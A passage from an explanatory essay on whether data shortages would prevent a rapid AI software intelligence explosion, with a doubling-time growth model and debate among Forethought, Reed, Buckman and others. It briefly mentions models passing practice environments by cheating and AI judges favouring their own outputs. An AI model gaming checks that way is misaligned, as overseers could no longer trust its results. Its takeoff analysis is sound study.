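Some of the money goes to experts who record their work step by step. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in Excel. A laboratory may have plenty of finished spreadsheets, but they do not show which figures the analyst entered first, what went wrong or how the analyst noticed.

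Laboratories also pay for environments where models practice tasks. One might contain a working copy of an email and calendar program, a task such as moving a meeting, and a check that the right people received the new time. Someone has to build all this and make sure the model can't pass by cheating. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites a dataset that took five months of human effort to generate.

*Explorer-Zero* tries to have the model create some of its own training tasks. A proposer explores an existing environment, writes a task and produces a way to check whether a solver has completed it. The two take turns training, so the tasks can change as the solver improves. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar method for planning problems such as scheduling, with conventional optimization software providing the correct answer. Both methods reduce the human work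 per task, but they still depend on an environment or software that responds correctly, which doesn't exist for many jobs.

### How much of exploration remains unsolved

When a program can check a task and the model can sometimes solve it, the model can now explore without people demonstrating the steps. More computing power allows more attempts, and training on the successful ones improves later attempts. The model's prior knowledge lets it solve some problems at the start, and practice on easier problems can help it solve harder ones.

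The problem of getting AI to choose what to practise is only partly solved. Models that propose tasks only for their difficulty drift towards useless ones, and the best remedies so far bring back some human guidance. But providing thirty-two problems or a page of instructions would not hold up a well-funded laboratory for long, so the need for this guidance gives the data argument little support.

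The harder problem is reliably judging what the AI produces. An AI could write a thousand school curricula in an afternoon, but finding out whether one of them improves children's reading takes months in real classrooms, and more computing power will not shorten that. Asking experienced teachers is quicker, which is one reason laboratories pay for expert judgment, but the teachers may be wrong.

The premise that people must build the data is therefore too strong for mathematics and much of programming, where people now mostly supply the starting material, the goals and the checks. It still fairly describes work that takes expert judgment or a slow trial to assess, and AI research includes both kinds of work.

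## Whether a shortage of data rules out a rapid takeoff

AI research needs a lot of expert judgment, and laboratories still get much of it from people. Progress can still accelerate, provided each step takes less human time than the one before.

Most writers on this question respond to the data argument in general, not to Buckman. Zvi Mowshowitz is an exception. In *AI #13*, a 2023 issue of a weekly AI newsletter, he replied to another of Buckman's essays, "I'm not worried about an AI apocalypse", in which Buckman placed the threat from superintelligence "on the other side of a paradigm shift". Buckman named some things that would change his mind, including an argument that a superintelligence explosion could happen without a breakthrough, and a historical case in which people deliberately fixed a major problem before the paradigm shift that exposed it.

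Mowshowitz asked why the need for a breakthrough should comfort anyone. He argued that if nothing people do beforehand can make the resulting AI safe, they should prevent the breakthrough. His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to restrict their own experiments in genetic engineering. He also saw a contradiction in Buckman's support for making AI safe by trial and error, since lessons from earlier systems might stop applying after a paradigm shift. These objections to Buckman's lack of worry would stand even if Buckman were right about the technology.

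### A growth model with and without human data

Whether a shortage of data would prevent a rapid takeoff depends on how the shortage changes from one improvement to the next. This is easier to see in a small model of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving algorithms, without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* says the central question is whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

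Let software quality mean how much ability a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let r be the number of times quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling quality then requires multiplying the total effort so far by 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, and software twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling also starts with researchers who work at twice the previous speed. So

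next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Here is what follows if the first doubling takes a year, before any allowance for data:

| Assumption | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| r = 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
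| r = 2, every doubling takes 50% longer | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 | 5 years |
| r = 2, with a delay factor that grows by 50% each time | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 | 13 years |
| r = 2, plus six months of human data work per doubling | 18, 14.5, 12, 10.2 | 8.3 years |

Even with r at 2 and no shortage of data, a thousandfold gain takes more than three years. For it to happen within one year, the first doubling would have to take about 3.6 months. The thousandfold figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level from vastly superhuman AI.

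If r is 0.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research and keeps improving itself. This is one way to make sense of Nathan Lambert's position in *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert, who trains language models for a living, thinks current models are general and useful enough that self-improvement may already have begun, but he does not expect a fast takeoff.

The value of r is very uncertain. Some estimates come from ten years of progress in computer vision and four years of progress in the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, both much narrower fields than AI research. The model also holds r constant, although good ideas may become harder to find. Thorstad argues that David Chalmers's and Nick Bostrom's leading philosophical defences of the singularity do not overcome this kind of doubt.

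Forethought expects a shortage of data to act like the constant 50 percent delay. Once AI surpasses the people it learned from, it can no longer draw on their expertise, which makes each further improvement harder by about the same amount. So if each step would have been shorter than the last without the shortage, it still will be. Forethought would be surprised if shortages of data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

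The conclusion depends heavily on the delay factor staying about the same from one doubling to the next. If r is 2, a delay factor that grows by more than about 41 percent per doubling cancels the acceleration. If r is only 1.2, growth of 12 percent is enough. Forethought gives a reason to expect a steady delay factor, but no measurement that rules out 12 percent growth.

A defender of the data argument could make the stronger claim that every doubling needs a batch of human-made data that nothing can replace. If each batch takes six months, progress speeds up at first, but no doubling can take less than six months. A thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, then takes at least five years, even if AI does its share of the work instantly. To get there in one year, people would have to finish each batch in about five weeks.

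But suppose better algorithms cut the human work by a fifth each time, so that the batches take 6 months, 4.8, 3.8 and so on. The total would never exceed 30 months, however many batches there were, and the acceleration would return. The data argument therefore works only if the human work per step stays roughly steady or grows, and many of its critics expect that work to shrink.

### Handing the data work to AI

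The most direct way to shrink the human share is to have AI build the tasks and datasets. Meta's *Autodata* describes an agent that does some of this. The agent prompts a "Challenger" model for a new training example and tests it on a weak solver and a strong one. If the task has a definite answer, the agent keeps the example only when the strong solver usually gets it right and the weak solver usually gets it wrong. For other tasks, a judge model compares the quality of the answers, for instance using criteria the Challenger wrote. When an example fails, the agent analyzes the results, changes its instructions to the Challenger and tries again. The two solvers can be the same model, with the strong one given more computing time to answer.

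This resembles the self-generated practice that already works in mathematics and programming, and it has the same weakness. If one model writes the question, the marking criteria and the answers, a high score may mean only that the answers match that model's preferences. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own writing. An AI that built its training data on such preferences could improve only at producing answers that it rates highly.

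Forethought thinks AI research is an unusually favourable case because AI laboratories do this work themselves. A company needs hospitals to cooperate if it wants its model to diagnose patients better, but it can see for itself where the model fails at real AI research. It can then have AI write demonstrations, tests and practice environments that target those failures. Human experts can still help while they are better at some parts of the work.

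To surpass those experts, the AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. So far, laboratories have mostly extracted skill that people already had. One way to go further is to let a model think for a long time about a problem and then train it to reach the same answer quickly. The improved model then thinks for a long time about harder problems, and the cycle repeats. This works only if thinking longer reliably produces better answers. Forethought points out that posing a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It also notes that the data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect of a data shortage is probably small.

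Tom Reed is less impressed by laboratories' current methods and doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by fixing failures one at a time. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing a single observed failure in a leading model. Cost alone is a weak objection, since 200 engineers could fix 10,000 such failures in about a year, which a rich laboratory could afford. The problem would be more serious if fixing one failure did little to prevent the next, so that the list never got shorter.

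Forethought partly agrees. It accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the start of the explosion, which it dates to the point where a laboratory would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Laboratories have plenty of code to train on but far fewer records of good research judgment. If practice on one task transfers poorly to others, they may have to create data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. So Buckman could be right that an explosion was not close even if Forethought is right that it would accelerate once it began.

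### Learning from less data

Forethought mainly argues that better algorithms will need less data. People learn jobs from far fewer examples than today's models need, so a method that needs less data must exist. Forethought expects AI to find one during a software explosion, using tasks it can practise inside a data centre.

One objection is that what AI learns on virtual tasks often fails in the real world. Forethought answers by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm, mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for string theory. AI companies could also test a new algorithm on very different digital tasks, such as accounting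 software and World of Warcraft, before relying on it elsewhere.

Reed replies that for most jobs the relevant data does not exist, and even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency does not help when there is nothing to learn from. For instance, the internet contains a lot of writing about negotiation but few step-by-step records of successful negotiations. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is different because the text is the work itself. Reed suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to code if the internet had never existed, to see how much this helped.

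Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap, because AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulation taught the right thing. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Other information does not exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly which new product customers will prefer until they can buy it, and even a better simulator could not supply preferences that nobody has formed yet.

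Forethought expects an AI to learn jobs quickly once it has access to them, not to know every job when it leaves the data centre. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of working experience. That seems a good answer for common jobs with quick results, like bookkeeping. It works less well for drug design, because four months of video would end long before the patients' results came in. Many companies also refuse to let AI developers train on their data. Forethought thinks that high payments or exclusive deals could persuade them, and that competition would put pressure on the rest.

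The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. Reed concludes that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. This could be true even if AI became vastly superhuman at AI research itself, where laboratories already have the problems and many of the ways to check solutions. Whether such an AI would count as far surpassing people depends on how many abilities one includes, but it could be dangerous even if it had never run a company.

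One of Reed's points does bear directly on AI research. Reed argues that models have come to do more with the same computing power mainly because their data improved, and that the record of purely algorithmic advances looks fairly weak. Forethought agrees that better data may explain a large part of the measured gains. Suppose past progress implied an r of 2, but half of the doublings came from better datasets that people built. Algorithms alone would then have an r of 1, and progress would not accelerate unless AI could take over the dataset work too. This weakens the reply that better algorithms will need less data, because some of the gains credited to algorithms may have come from better data.

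New algorithms also create a data problem. Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A model that needs many examples will not learn much from the inventor's paper alone, so AI would have to generate a whole literature. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It slows progress until models can master a new idea from a few descriptions, an ability that the explosion is supposed to provide.

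### Waiting for a breakthrough

Even if rapid self-improvement requires a breakthrough, it might come suddenly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence but still expects a very fast takeoff. In a 2023 comment reprinted in *AI #13*, he complained that people confuse the risk from language models with the risk from future AI in general. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* argues that a different, more brain-like kind of AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research.

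If Byrnes is right, the modest abilities of today's alternatives to language models are weak evidence of how much time is left. But his scenario depends on a method that nobody has found yet, and although the breakthrough might be sudden, it could come next year or in thirty years.

AI could shorten the search. It has already found new constructions in mathematics, and an idea for a learning algorithm is also fairly easy to test, at least in a first trial, by training a small model with it and measuring the result. An AI could run thousands of such trials. But some methods show their advantage only in large models, which take a great deal of computing power to train. Forethought suggests that software progress might be half as fast if laboratories could not keep increasing the size of their training runs. That would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, and doublings that had been getting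 shorter would instead get longer, taking 12, 15 and 19 months. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", but it classifies the problem as a shortage of computing power, so by its account data may not be the most serious obstacle.

### AI's record as a researcher

Transformer lists Jack Clark among those who think self-improvement is already starting, though it describes current systems as assistants to human programmers. Reed quotes Clark calling the full automation of AI research "a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". How close full automation is depends on which parts of research AI can do.

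AI is improving quickly at work with checkable answers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the best models had reached about an hour, and that time horizons on its largely software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress seemed to be faster among the newest models in the study.

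A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at improving AI. Laboratories were also adding chips and collecting more human data during this period, so the trend does not show what AI would achieve by improving its own software.

AI has also done well at research when someone has defined the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the ones that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small case of AI improving itself, and direct evidence against the view that AI can only carry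 out people's ideas. But 1 percent is far less than a doubling. People also chose the problems and supplied the scoring method, and much of research is working out what to measure.

It is harder to measure how well AI can judge which research is worth doing. One could ask a model to choose the better of two proposals, over many pairs, and compare its choices with experts' choices. But guessing would match the experts about half the time, so 60 matches out of 100 pairs would be barely distinguishable from luck, and the experts might be wrong. Forethought concedes that records of good research judgment are scarce. That scarcity is a reason to expect AI to be weaker at such judgment than at coding, and it supports the data argument better than anything in METR's figures.

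Poor AI judgment would slow a laboratory only if people could not supply their own judgment quickly enough. A good researcher might need an afternoon to choose between two proposals, far less than the six months of data work in the growth model. If a few such decisions could direct thousands of agents for a month, people would remain essential and progress could still be very fast. The need for human judgment would slow progress much more if the agents needed correcting every day, or if nobody could tell a good decision from a bad one until a long experiment ended.
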